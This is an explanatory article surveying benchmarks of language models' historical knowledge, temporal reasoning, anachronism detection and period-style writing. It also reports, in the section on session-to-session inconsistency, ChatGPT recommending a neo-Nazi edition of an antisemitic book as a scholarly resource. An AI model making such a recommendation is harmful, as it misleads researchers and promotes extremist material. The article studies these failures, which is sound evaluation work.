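Every model did at least as well as 94% of the students. The exam papers and official answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training. But scores are not highest for the 2023 paper, which has been online longest, and this suggests that any such exposure did not help much. Every short question comes with source material, such as a text, map or photograph, so the examination tests reading as well as knowledge.

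Models averaged only 25% on a question that asked which of two fragments of a chronicle described later events. Trzoss and colleagues found that six of the eight models compared the contents of the fragments without considering who wrote them and in what circumstances, an error they call "source decontextualization". Other errors came from putting events in the wrong order or period.

A nearly perfect essay mark is poor evidence of historical judgment. All the models except GPT-4o got almost full marks, so the essays hardly distinguished between them. But some topics contained a claim that a good answer should dispute, for instance that wars with Turkey did most to cause Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 wrongly agreed with the claim in two-thirds of its essays on such topics, yet these essays averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that disputed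 it.

### Does accuracy follow the amount written?

A model that learns about societies from written text should know most about the societies people have written about most. The HiST-LLM results only partly fit this prediction. The table gives the seven models' average balanced accuracy for each region.

| Region | Average score | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 42.1% | 2,178 |
| Central and South Asia | 40.7% | 8,140 |
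| North America | 40.4% | 1,915 |
| North Africa and West Asia | 39.5% | 8,525 |
| East and South-East Asia | 39.4% | 8,432 |
| Europe | 38.9% | 4,828 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 36.5% | 1,547 |
| Oceania | 35.5% | 1,012 |

Europe ranks sixth of the eight regions, although much of the training text must be about European history. The results by period fit the prediction even less well. The models averaged 45.1% on questions about 8000 to 6000 BCE and 35.7% on those about 1500 to 2000 CE, their worst period.

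Many questions about early periods are probably easier. One example in the paper is whether a society of 7800 to 7200 BCE had written fiction. A model can answer "absent" without any information about that society, because writing began thousands of years later. Answering the same question about a kingdom of 1400 CE requires some information about that kingdom.

The questions on the recent period also cover different kinds of societies from the earlier ones. Hauser and colleagues give scores for 35 places, and the models did especially badly on several that were home to small or little-documented societies. The models averaged about 33% on nine of these, including the Chuuk Islands in Micronesia, the Lena valley in Siberia and the Kapuasi basin in Borneo. Seshat's entries for the nine places mostly cover the period after 1500. If all 2,115 questions about these places do too, they make up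 almost a third of the questions on that period. Without them, the score for 1500 to 2000 would be about 37%, compared with 38.5% for the five centuries before. This rough calculation suggests that about half of the drop comes from the choice of societies.

Among well-documented places, more writing gave the models no obvious advantage. They scored 38.1% on Latium, whose history includes ancient Rome, but 41.8% on the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico and 43.5% on Susiana in south-western Iran. Having very little writing about a society may therefore hurt accuracy, but more books about Rome make hardly any difference to questions of this kind.

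The low scores for small societies may instead be due to questions that historians would find hard too. They would have to infer more from thin evidence and would disagree more often about the right answer. HiST-LLM can't rule this out because no human took the test. Choosing a category can also be difficult in itself. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models had to identify features of rituals in 567 texts on 73 cultures, and they struggled even though they were given the descriptions.

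ProHist-Bench gives mixed evidence on whether models and people find the same questions hard. Models averaged 20.9 on ordinary questions and 8.4 on those that the historians had labelled hard, so expert judgments of difficulty do predict where models fail. But historians without books did worst on questions of fact, scoring 22. Qwen3-235B scored 37 on these questions and Gemini 3 Pro almost 40, so facts that people find hard to remember are not necessarily hard for models.

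Scores were also lower for the Liao and Jin dynasties than for the Tang, Song and Ming. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the Liao and Jin having left fewer texts. The historians may also have scored lower on these two dynasties, but their scores are broken down only by type of question.

A better test gives the same questions to models with different training data, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain a gap in their scores. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, both from Chinese companies, scored well above GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ProHist-Bench, and their training data probably includes more Chinese text. The evidence is still imperfect, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro also did very well and a Chinese model marked the answers.

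The Polish results also count against the rival explanation. On short questions, six of the eight models scored between 2.3 and 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. At least three of the six questions that students found hardest concerned France or Germany, and none of the six was among the models' three hardest. If Polish questions were simply harder, students should have had trouble with them too. However, the students had spent years learning Polish history, so they are not a neutral standard.

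Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best models, did almost equally well on Polish and world history. Poland has a large literature of its own, and the strongest models may now have learned enough of it for a school examination. This result is weak evidence of how well they know the history of the Chuuk Islands, where they have much less text to learn from.

### Different answers in different sessions

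A high score can also hide how unstable the answers are. Waddington, of the University of Leeds, asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938. ChatGPT named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author instead of Ernst Hiemer. After Waddington corrected the error, ChatGPT pointed to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels' diary, and Waddington found the entry in the original source.

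In a later session, ChatGPT answered that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it recommended a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to Streicher as a martyr, calling it a scholarly resource. Anyone who saw only the correct reference to the diary would have concluded that the model knew about it.

The contradiction may have arisen because OpenAI changed the model between sessions, or because ChatGPT searched the web in one and not in another. The conversation about the author may also have helped ChatGPT find the diary entry. Even without such differences, answers can vary because generation is partly random. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly in each new session. Over three sessions, it will give at least one right and one wrong answer 72% of the time.

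HiST-LLM could not detect this, because Hauser and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes the program choose the most probable token every time. If a single token decides the answer, the program gives the same answer whether that token has a probability of 51% or 99%. Trzoss and colleagues used the default temperature and asked each question three times. On a 2025 question about which of three documents was the oldest, GPT-5.4 earned a point in only one of three attempts.

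Repeating the same question is still not enough, because the answer can depend on how somebody asks. *Preserving Historical Truth* tested several medium-sized models on 500 contested events from 45 countries, with eleven kinds of request for each event. How often the models distorted or left out established facts depended on the kind of request, the model and the country. To find out whether ChatGPT has a stable belief about Goebbels' diary, one would have to ask in many new sessions and in different words, and also check whether its answers agree on things that follow from the entry, such as when Goebbels knew of the book.

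## Dates, order and the detection of anachronisms

Dates are a good way to check whether a model's answers are consistent, because some dates rule out others. A model that dates the telephone to 1876 and Abraham Lincoln's death to 1865 should also answer that Lincoln never made a phone call. If a model answers that he did, it may have a date wrong, or it may have both dates right and fail to compare them. Dividing temporal reasoning into five operations helps distinguish these faults.

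| Operation | Example | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a date | When did Bell patent the telephone? | 1876 |
| Compare two intervals | Could Lincoln have phoned anyone? | No, 1809–1865 ends before 1876 |
| Put events in order | California's statehood, the discovery of gold, the start of the Mexican–American War | War (1846), gold (1848), statehood (1850) |
| Compute a duration | How long after the discovery of gold did California become a state? | January 1848 to September 1850, a little over two and a half years |
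| Apply a fact that held only for a time | Who was US president when the gold was found? | James Polk, in office 1845–1849 |

### Did Aristotle use a laptop?

To detect an anachronism, one compares intervals. If *A* existed from *a*₁ to *a*₂ and *B* from *b*₁ to *b*₂, they can have met only if

max(*a*₁, *b*₁) ≤ min(*a*₂, *b*₂),

that is, if the later of the two starts comes no later than the earlier of the two ends. Aristotle lived from 384 to 322 BCE. Companies began selling laptops in the early 1980s, and people still use them. The later start is about 1981 and the earlier end is 322 BCE, so Aristotle missed the laptop by some 2,300 years.

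*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that don't state the steps needed to answer them. To answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", a reader has to realise that they should compare dates, which "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" would have made explicit. About a tenth of the 100 questions the researchers examined depended on time. With access to Wikipedia, the researchers answered 87% of a sample correctly, while their best system, far weaker than current models, scored about 66% on the test set.

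Some of these questions have a narrower gap between the dates. One asks whether the 40th US president forwarded lolcats (captioned pictures of cats) to his friends. Ronald Reagan died in 2004, and lolcats spread online from about 2005. A model therefore needs both dates to within a year and has to use Reagan's lifetime instead of his presidency.

Comparing two people's lifespans can rule out contact between them but can't show that contact was plausible. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, ran into this problem when they asked GPT-4.1 whether historical figures could have exchanged letters with US presidents. For Rutherford Hayes and Dwight Eisenhower, the model first answered that they couldn't have met. It then identified an overlap in their lives from 1890 to 1893 and called a meeting possible but implausible. Eisenhower was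 two years old when Hayes died, so each answer has some merit. The researchers switched to asking only whether people were alive at the same time.

### Where comparing dates fails

A test for anachronisms that compares the dates of things can misjudge a language model's text, because words change meaning. For example, a sentence about an astronomer hiring a computer in 1770 could be accurate, because "computer" then meant a person who did calculations. A test that used the date of the electronic computer would wrongly flag it.

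Many ideas have no start date. A Swiss medical student coined "nostalgia" in 1688 as a name for severe homesickness. It would be an anachronism for a Roman soldier to use the word, though he could have missed home. Historians disagree about whether medieval people could be nationalists, so if a model dates nationalism to a particular year, its answer reflects one side of that debate.

A model can also misrepresent a period using only things that existed at the time. Colour photography dates from experiments in 1861, so a colour photograph of the 1890s passes the interval test, but FLUX.1 made far too many of them for the 19th century. The finished wooden street in a gold rush town also passes, since some towns had one. In both cases the feature appears too often, which can't be seen from a single picture. The test can therefore catch anachronisms but not most media stereotypes. Dates also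 have to be tied to places, because in 1500 potatoes were an ordinary food in Peru but unknown in Ireland.

An object can also be anachronistic because it had already gone out of use. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman give inventions no end date, which is sensible for telephones but would allow a powdered wig in a mining camp of 1849. Benchmarks tend to test only for objects that are too new. All 45 objects that Park and colleagues inserted into old photographs for AnachroBench came into use after 1930. A picture of London in 1925 in which every vehicle is a horse-drawn carriage would contain none of these objects but would still be badly out of date.

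Even the start of an interval can be uncertain. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman define a "grey zone" between an invention and its first recorded use in the White House, and they exclude any president whose term overlaps it. This removes most of the cases that historians would argue about, but the answer key still has problems. The paper marks as wrong GPT-4.1's answer that Ulysses Grant could not have used the White House telephone. That answer is at least as good as the key, since the paper itself reports that the White House had no telephone until 1879, two years after Grant left office.

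### Reasoning about invented facts

A model can answer a question about real events from memory, without comparing dates. In *Test of Time*, Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini Advanced a list of the football club Chelsea's coaches with their dates and asked who came before Mauricio Pochettino. It correctly named Frank Lampard, who had returned for a second spell. When they replaced the names with labels such as E2 and E4 but kept the same dates, the model picked the wrong coach.

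The benchmark has two parts. The semantic part has 2,800 questions about invented facts, which no model can have read about, for instance which entity "was the R17 of E69 in year 1932". A program generates networks of these relationships and gives each one a start and an end. The arithmetic part has 1,850 questions that require calculation, such as how many days old Stella was when William was 400 days old.

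The three models tested, all now obsolete, did well at finding one fact and badly at combining several. They scored 89–93% on questions about when a relationship began or ended, but 24–36% on listing entities in chronological order. In the arithmetic part, they scored 74–90% on time zones and 14–16% on durations. About a fifth to a quarter of the wrong durations from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were within a day of the right answer, and leap years were a common cause of error.

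GPT-4 scored 92% on anonymised extracts from Wikidata, a database of real facts, and 40% on networks in which every entity was linked to every other. Fatemi and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the shape of the networks, but the number of links may explain all of it. The Wikidata extracts had 25 links on average, and the fully connected networks had 620. Across all seven kinds of network, the three models' average accuracy fell with each increase in the number of links.

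The order of the facts in the prompt also affected the models' scores, although the correct answers didn't depend on it. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46% when the facts were in random order and 74% when they were grouped by entity and sorted by date. GPT-4 rose only from 61% to 63%. A system that first arranged the facts on a timeline would score the same either way, so Claude was probably relying on related facts being close together in the text.

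Models have since improved greatly. The best of the three, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 67% on the semantic part, while Wizwand's *Test of Time* page, which lists benchmark results, gives a best score of 93.1%. Newer benchmarks are designed to be harder. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) chains the arithmetic questions so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) generates new puzzles of controlled difficulty from the 13 ways two time intervals can relate, such as one containing the other or both starting together.

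Test of Time assumes that understanding the logic of time and calculating with dates are separate skills. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training six small language models on parts of Test of Time and of another benchmark, TRAM. Training raised scores on the same part of the same benchmark by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points, but changed scores on the matching part of the other benchmark by between –3.2 and +1.1 points. A general skill at date arithmetic should have carried over from one benchmark to the other.

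Abbood and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how much knowledge, logic and calculation each question in nine datasets required. Whatever kind of question they trained the models on, the largest gains were mostly in knowledge and reading comprehension. They conclude that current benchmarks largely reward models for remembering how time usually works. This conclusion fits questions about real events better than the invented ones in Test of Time, where there is little to remember. The six models they trained had at most 12 billion parameters, and a larger one showed some transfer in arithmetic (3.7 points), so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

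### Recalling and ordering real dates

In historical questions, recalling the facts is often harder for models than reasoning about them. *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced TempReason, a benchmark with questions such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. A model trained for the task gave exactly the right answer 1.4% of the time from memory and 14.8% of the time with a text to consult. Models reasoned much better when the prompt supplied the relevant facts.

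Models still have some difficulty with dates when they are given a text to read. *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions* (2021) includes a reading test whose hard version asks about years that need not appear in the text, so the reader has to work out which interval contains the year. On this version, the best system scored 45% and people scored 87%.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman separated memory from ordering in a different way. They asked GPT-4.1 what year many twentieth-century events happened and kept 100 that it dated correctly. The model then ordered pairs of these events without a mistake. But it got lists of five completely right in only 45% of trials and lists of ten in 10%, and it never got a list of twenty completely right.

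Most of these lists were nearly right. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.88 for lists of ten, which means 94% of the pairs were correct. A list of ten contains 45 pairs, so nearly three pairs per list were still in the wrong order. GPT-4.1 had given the right year for every event, so missing knowledge can't explain these mistakes.

Reasoning before answering solved the problem, at least for US presidents. GPT-5 at medium or high effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking sorted lists of up to 43 presidents perfectly. Presidents are an easy case because a model can recite the whole sequence and leave out the names that aren't on the list. Claude did much the same in the sample of its reasoning that the paper describes. This method wouldn't work for twentieth-century events in general, because nobody can recite them all in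 order.

### Benchmarks for finding anachronisms

The simplest tests use single sentences. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a task in which a model has to detect whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as Lincoln turning on a microphone at Gettysburg. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman had GPT-4.1 classify statements about presidents, such as "Barack Obama used generative AI while president", as possible or impossible.

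Two benchmarks from 2026 use pictures. One, AnachroBench, has old photographs with modern objects in them. The other is TAB-VLM, from *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026). It uses photographs of 1,600 Indian artefacts, from prehistoric pottery to modern works, and its questions include which materials did not yet exist when an object was made.

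| Test | Size | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about presidents | Lists of 6 or 20 statements | Not tested | GPT-4.1, 98.2–99.8% |
| TAB-VLM | 600 questions | Not tested (guessing: 12.8%) | GPT-5.2, 58.7% |
| AnachroBench, modern object already noticed | 1,600 pairs of photographs | 88.9% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 92.2% |

GPT-4.1 made few errors with presidents, and most involved dates that were close together. For example, it accepted that John Quincy Adams "appeared in a photograph while president", although he left office in 1829, a decade before photography became practical. A famous photograph of Adams dates from 1843. The model may have relied on the association between Adams and the photograph without checking whether he was president when it was taken.

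Adding more intervals made the task harder. When asked whether several presidents were all alive at the same time, GPT-4.1 scored 95% for pairs, 91% for groups of three and 85% for groups of four, on lists in which half the groups overlapped. It usually erred by missing a real overlap. When every group of four on the list had been alive together, it got only 62% right.

In TAB-VLM, GPT-5.2 scored 92.1% on questions about materials but only 37.2% on putting four artefacts in chronological order. Ranjan and colleagues infer that models handle memorised facts better than "genuine temporal cognition". A simpler explanation may be that GPT-5.2 has trouble dating the artefacts, not sorting the dates. A model can often answer the question about materials by choosing the most modern one, without dating the artefact. To order four artefacts, it must judge the age of each from its appearance, and GPT-5.2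 chose the right period for a single artefact only 65% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would date all four correctly 18% of the time (0.65⁴). It did better than that on the ordering task because a wrong date doesn't always change the order.

Models also tended to treat worn objects as older. GPT-5.2 placed a weathered sculpture from the Classical period before a well-preserved Bronze Age seal, although the seal was at least 2,000 years older.

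### Noticing an object and using its date

AnachroBench comes closest to showing why a model that sees a modern object may still accept the scene. The three people who took the test for comparison rejected 88.9% of the edited photographs in which they had noticed the object, a slightly lower share than the two Gemini models. On a stricter measure that also requires accepting the original photograph, people averaged 88% across the eight countries and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83%. The commercial models accepted at least 84% of photographs with an added object that suited the period, so they weren't rejecting pictures simply because they had been edited.

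Averaged over all 18 models, noticing a helicopter led to a rejection about 60% of the time, while noticing a traffic cone did so only 20% of the time. Helicopters are a familiar sign of the modern world, but few people could say when traffic cones came into use.

Park and colleagues then chose 84 difficult pairs. Six models had noticed the object in every pair, but at least four of the six had accepted each edited scene. When asked for their evidence, the models mentioned the object in 165 of 175 correct answers but only 28 of 329 wrong ones.

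Next, the researchers added the object's name and the date it came into use to the question. GPT-4o's score for judging both photographs correctly rose from 10.7% to 92.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 72.6% to 91.7%. Llama-3.2-11B stayed at 4.8%, so it apparently couldn't use the date even when given it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have improved because the added text supplied a date it lacked or because it drew the model's attention to the object. Naming the object without the date would show which explanation is right.

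A request for a scene doesn't mention consistency, so it gives a model even less help than a question about a photograph. In the HistVis test by De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, GPT-4o flagged headphones as an anachronism in period scenes, and Stable Diffusion 3 drew such devices. This shows that the knowledge needed to avoid the error is easy to get by asking a language model, though it doesn't prove that a single model can have that knowledge and fail to use it, because the test compared two different models.

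To avoid anachronisms in a scene from 1849, a model has to check every object, word and idea against that year, including those the user didn't ask about. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested a much simpler kind of filtering by asking models to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia and sort them. GPT-4.1 never picked the right set in 100 attempts, while GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort did so every time. A model that reasons could likewise draft a scene, list its contents, check their dates and revise. High scores on these benchmarks are good evidence that current models could carry out most of the clear-cut checks, but much weaker evidence that a model will make them when the user asks only for a street scene set in 1849.

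## Writing in the voice of a past period

A sentence can use only words and objects that existed in a period and still not sound like that period. A medical textbook of 1888 says that "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." Asked the same question, a modern language model answered, "The primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation." Every word of the model's answer existed in 1888, so checking when each word came into use would reveal no error. But the phrase "primary driver" is rare before 1960, and it changes the meaning slightly, because "primary" allows for other causes and the textbook names only one.

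Writing a page in the voice of 1888 involves hundreds of such choices. The simplest way to get them right would be to show a model real prose from the period and ask for more like it.

### Examples and fine-tuning

In May 2025, Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens tested how well GPT-4o could imitate prose from 1905 to 1914 by having it continue real passages from those years. They dated the continuations with a separate program, which they had trained to estimate when a text was written, and measured how far the results diverged from those for real prose. A divergence of 0 would mean that the program's estimates did not differ between the two.

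The divergence was 0.310 with one example of period prose in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so adding examples brought no improvement. Fine-tuning the model on period prose, which means training the finished model further on those texts, reduced the divergence to 0.002.

Human experts could still often tell the difference. When asked to find the real passage among four, they picked it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's passage 30% of the time, where guessing would give 25% each. The dating program missed whatever the experts noticed, perhaps because it had learned only to tell periods apart, and a passage can use the vocabulary of 1910 without making any point that a writer of that time would have thought worth making.

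Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation might need a model trained on period prose from the start. Ordinary models have since improved, which weakens that conclusion, at least for style.

Asking people how plausible a passage was, without giving them anything to compare it with, worked poorly. No living reader grew up with the prose of 1910, and even specialists know it mostly from the books that later generations kept reading. Real writing is also full of oddities, so a reader who finds a strange phrase in a single passage can't easily tell whether it was the author's habit or a model's error, and two readers may judge it differently.

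In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) showed two members of an English faculty ten Victorian passages and ten generated by TimeCapsule, a small model trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875. The experts judged the real passages to be machine-made 45% of the time. One rejected a passage by Trollope as "bad writing mimicking a known cadence". The other rejected Dickens because of the phrase "brick-and-mortar", which he took for jargon from the early days of Amazon. The same expert accepted a generated passage about a country parish as Victorian because it was "Boring as hell", although stray asterisks interrupted the text.

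The published figures imply that one expert got 16 of the 20 passages right and the other only 11, and that they agreed on 13. Grigorian and Yaghoobian see a crisis of authenticity, in which generative models have made the cues that scholars rely on less dependable. Two readers can't establish that, especially as nobody knows how they would have done before such models existed. The two experts also answered "machine-made" in 25 of their 40 judgments, so some of their mistakes probably came from general suspicion, because they expected fakes.

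It is easier to compare two passages than to judge one, because the reader only has to decide which is odder, not how odd a real Victorian could be.

### Chronologic: 866 questions about 1831 to 1930

Underwood and colleagues built their next project, Chronologic, around comparisons. The benchmark, from September 2026, has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question begins with a frame that gives details of the source, such as its genre, date and author, and the model has to answer in a way that fits them.

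| Type of question | Source in the frame | Task | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | American encyclopedia, 1897 | Give Philip V's title before he became king of Spain | Duke of Anjou |
| Inference | Scottish engineering textbook, 1895 | Calculate the force needed to move part of a lathe | 13.36 lbs |
| Abstention | Radio hobbyists' textbook, 1924 | Name the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna | "Insufficient information" |
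| Cloze | Book about Argentina, 1910 | Supply a missing clause about French trade | French trade will flourish "wherever there are women and luxury" |
| Character | Novel set in Alaska, 1892 | Write what a character says at a given moment | The dialogue in the novel |
| Constrained generation | Theosophical magazine, 1903 | State what can be affirmed about the soul after death | The passage in the magazine |

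The antenna question is designed to catch anachronisms. Ferrite rod antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so a model that lists their real advantages is using knowledge from after its assigned year.

All the sources are published writing, so educated people wrote a disproportionate share of them. The Chronologic team acknowledges that a model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a very different test. The questions are also unevenly spread over time, with about two-thirds dated after 1880.

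The team tests models in two ways. One, *likelihood scoring*, uses the probability a model assigns to each of several given answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The wrong answers include sentences from other books of the time, sentences by language models and sentences the team wrote. A model does well if it gives high probability to the real answer and low probability to the rest.

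Talkie-1930, a model trained on text from before 1931, came first in every category of this test. Models trained mostly on recent text sometimes did worse than guessing on the longer answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences compound. If a model assigns each token of a modern-sounding answer a 10% higher probability than the matching token of the real one, the modern answer is 45 times as probable after 40 tokens (1.1⁴⁰). What the answers claim then hardly affects which one the model ranks higher.

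In *free generation*, the model writes its own answer. For 520 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares this answer with the real one without being told which is which, and the model fails if Claude judges the real one more accurate or relevant. In a check on answers of known quality, Claude passed about 3% of the wrong ones and failed about 4% of the valid ones.

### Scoring answers that fit more or less well

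The other 346 questions, including all those that ask for a passage or dialogue, have no single right answer. The team scores these on a graduated scale. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, first compares every pair of prepared answers, real and false, and chooses the one that fits the context better. It judges each pair twice with the order reversed, because judges tend to favour one position. From the results the team estimates a strength θ for each answer, such that

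*P*(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^–(θ_A – θ_B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. The new answer then goes through the same comparisons with the prepared ones and receives a strength of its own. If Δ is the difference between that strength and the average strength of the real answers, the score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^–(*a* + *b*Δ)).

The team estimated *b* from answers of known quality and chose *a* so that an average real answer scores 0.9.

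One question concerns the new 15-inch smooth-bore guns in American coastal forts in 1861, and whether rifled guns would replace them. The two real passages, from a book by the army engineer J. G. Barnard, have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. GPT-4o wrote that both types would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Its answer has a strength of –1.65, which gives a score of 0.159. The judge doesn't record its reasons, but the instructions for this question warn against too much confidence that rifled guns would win. The words and objects in GPT-4o's answer all fit the period, but the answer shows hindsight, because an engineer in 1861 didn't know that rifled guns would win.

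Claude Opus 5 wrote one of the prepared false answers, and its strength, 1.34, is almost equal to that of the weaker of Barnard's own passages. An answer as strong as that passage would score only about 0.72 under the formula. Real writing varies in how well it seems to suit its own context, so a model's score on one question means little. The judge in this case was also a Claude model and may favour answers from other Claude models, so the team did not score any Claude model on the benchmark.

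To check the scoring model, six people compared 90 pairs of answers written by models, with two people judging each pair. They agreed with each other 67% of the time and with the scoring model 69% of the time. These figures are lower than they would be for typical answers because the team deliberately included many close pairs. They still show that the scoring model is about as reliable as one human reader, though neither is very reliable at this task.

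### Knowledge is ahead of writing

The table gives free-generation scores for some of the models. The date error is the average difference between the date a dating program assigns to the model's prose and the date in the frame. A positive number means the prose is too modern. Authenticity measures how closely the prose resembles human writing of the period, according to a program trained to tell the two apart.

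| Model | Knowledge | Cloze | Generation | Date error (years) | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 35.0 | 26.0 | +79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.9 | 65.6 | 44.0 | +27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 62.7 | 38.9 | 53.8 | +2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 68.0 | –1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.3 | 91.0 | 71.7 | +6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 93.0 | 71.4 | +4.0 | 23.7 |
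| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.2 | 85.8 | 60.9 | +14.9 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.4 | 85.7 | 66.6 | +6.6 | 24.0 |
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 22.6 | 6.3 | 32.9 | +12.6 | 32.1 |

The recent commercial models answer nearly all the knowledge questions correctly, but none scores above 71.7 for generation. Part of this gap comes from the scale, which is set so that the average real passage scores 90 rather than 100. Without that adjustment, the average real passage would have scored somewhere between 33 and 65. A generation score of 71.7 therefore doesn't mean that 71.7% of the passages were convincing, and it is meaningful only in relation to the other scores.

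For every 10 points between two models' scores, the chance that a reader prefers the better model's answer rises about 5 percentage points above 50%. A reader would choose GPT-5.6 over GPT-4o about 73% of the time. Readers did not compare real passages with the models' answers, but if the same rate applied, they would prefer the real passages to GPT-5.6's answers about 59% of the time. That margin is small, but it couldn't be very large when readers agree on only two-thirds of pairs. Gaps of less than 11 points between models could be due to chance, so the table doesn't establish how the five newest models rank at generation.

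GPT-4o's date error agrees with the results from 2025. Given a frame dated 1884, it would on average write prose that sounds like 1963. GPT-6 Astra's average error is four years, without fine-tuning and with only the frame as a guide. The team also writes that the dating program usually places a GPT-6 response within four years of its target date. The four-year figure can't support that claim because it is a signed average, in which early and late errors cancel. Even on a single real passage, the program is typically off by about 17 years.

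A second measure, called date fidelity, deals with most of this problem. The team ranks the dating error of each generated passage among the errors for real passages of similar date and length. If a model wrote exactly like the period, its ranks would be spread evenly from lowest to highest. The score is 100 for an even spread and 0 if every passage falls at one extreme. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 and GPT-4o 19.6, so prompting can now get a model to write in the style of roughly the right decade without special training.

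Judging by its authenticity score, GPT-6 Astra, when prompted, writes prose that has the right date but is still recognisably the work of a language model. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on only 340 examples from 160 old books raised its authenticity score from 11.9 to 88.4 but cut its cloze score from 65.6 to 38.9. The model sounded more like the period but became worse at working out what a book of the period would have said. The team advises against giving authenticity much weight because fine-tuning raises it so easily.

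Talkie was not trained on modern prose, but it writes in the style of a requested decade less accurately than GPT-5.4. Its training text covers a whole century, so it still has to learn how the decades differ, like any other model. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Breen, 2026), the historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 separate copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. In Chronologic, its prose resembled writing from later than the requested period, so the year it gives is a poor guide to the period of its style. The team also suspects that Talkie's chat training did not prepare it for instructions as complicated as a cloze question.

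The two kinds of test measure different abilities. A good score in free generation shows that a model can produce one suitable answer, perhaps after long reasoning. Likelihood scoring shows whether its probabilities match those of the period's writing. A historian studying manners could use these probabilities to estimate how predictable the advice in a 1910 conduct book would have been in other decades, countries or genres. The team thinks no model, including Talkie, is good enough at this for research yet.

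Nobody has measured how well people do on Chronologic. A human score would be hard to interpret because almost no one today has reason to write like an artillery engineer of 1861. Models released after September 2026 also have no published scores.

### Swapping the contexts

A model could score well by using one generic old-fashioned voice and ignoring the details of the frame. To test this, the team gave GPT-5.4 the same questions with the frames shuffled, so that each question came with the description of a different source. Its score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 on generation, from 93.1 to 85.9 on knowledge, and from 89.9 to 83.7 on cloze.

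The model therefore uses the frame, especially where social context matters most. By the team's conversion, a reader would prefer the answer with the right frame about 57% of the time. But GPT-5.4 with the wrong frame outscored GPT-4.1 with the right one. Many questions contain their own clues, such as a quoted paragraph from the book or a reference to guns "recently produced", and a strong model can infer a good deal from them.

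The drop also combines two effects, because a shuffled frame removes the right description and supplies a misleading one. The misleading description will do more harm to a model that follows its instructions faithfully. Running the questions with no frame would show how much a correct description helps.

### Recognising a weak imitation

The team also showed each reasoning model its own wrong or weak answers, each paired with the real answer, and asked it to choose between the two. Every model did clearly better than chance, rejecting its own answer between 71% and 84% of the time.

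So a model that writes an unconvincing passage can often identify the real one as better. It might do this without a feeling for the period, since the real passages come from published texts and the model may have memorized some of them in training. It could also recognize the machine-written answer by its general style, as the authenticity program does. That would not help with a short factual answer, but it could help a lot with a paragraph. And the test used only answers that another judge had already ranked below the real one, which removes the hardest pairs.

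An informal trial suggests that models may notice more than general style. The team gave Claude Opus 5 four sentences about sleeves: two from American ladies' magazines of the 1870s, one from an older text and one from a language model. Claude picked out both the older sentence and the generated one. It noted that the generated sentence named no fabric or known type of sleeve, described a shape that mixed the fashions of two decades, and ended by praising the "light and graceful effect". It placed the older sentence in Britain around 1825 to 1835, partly because "pelisse" was still the ordinary word for a coat. This is one example that the team selected, and a model's account of its reasoning may not describe how it reached its choice. But the details about clothing can be checked, and a historian of dress would use the same kind of evidence.

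Research on other tasks conflicts on whether judging is easier for models than writing. Peter West and colleagues (2024) concluded that models learn to generate more readily than they learn to understand. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found the reverse for facts. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them during training. The models could confirm the right answer before they could produce it. Later training on unrelated facts also damaged their ability to produce answers more than their ability to recognize them.

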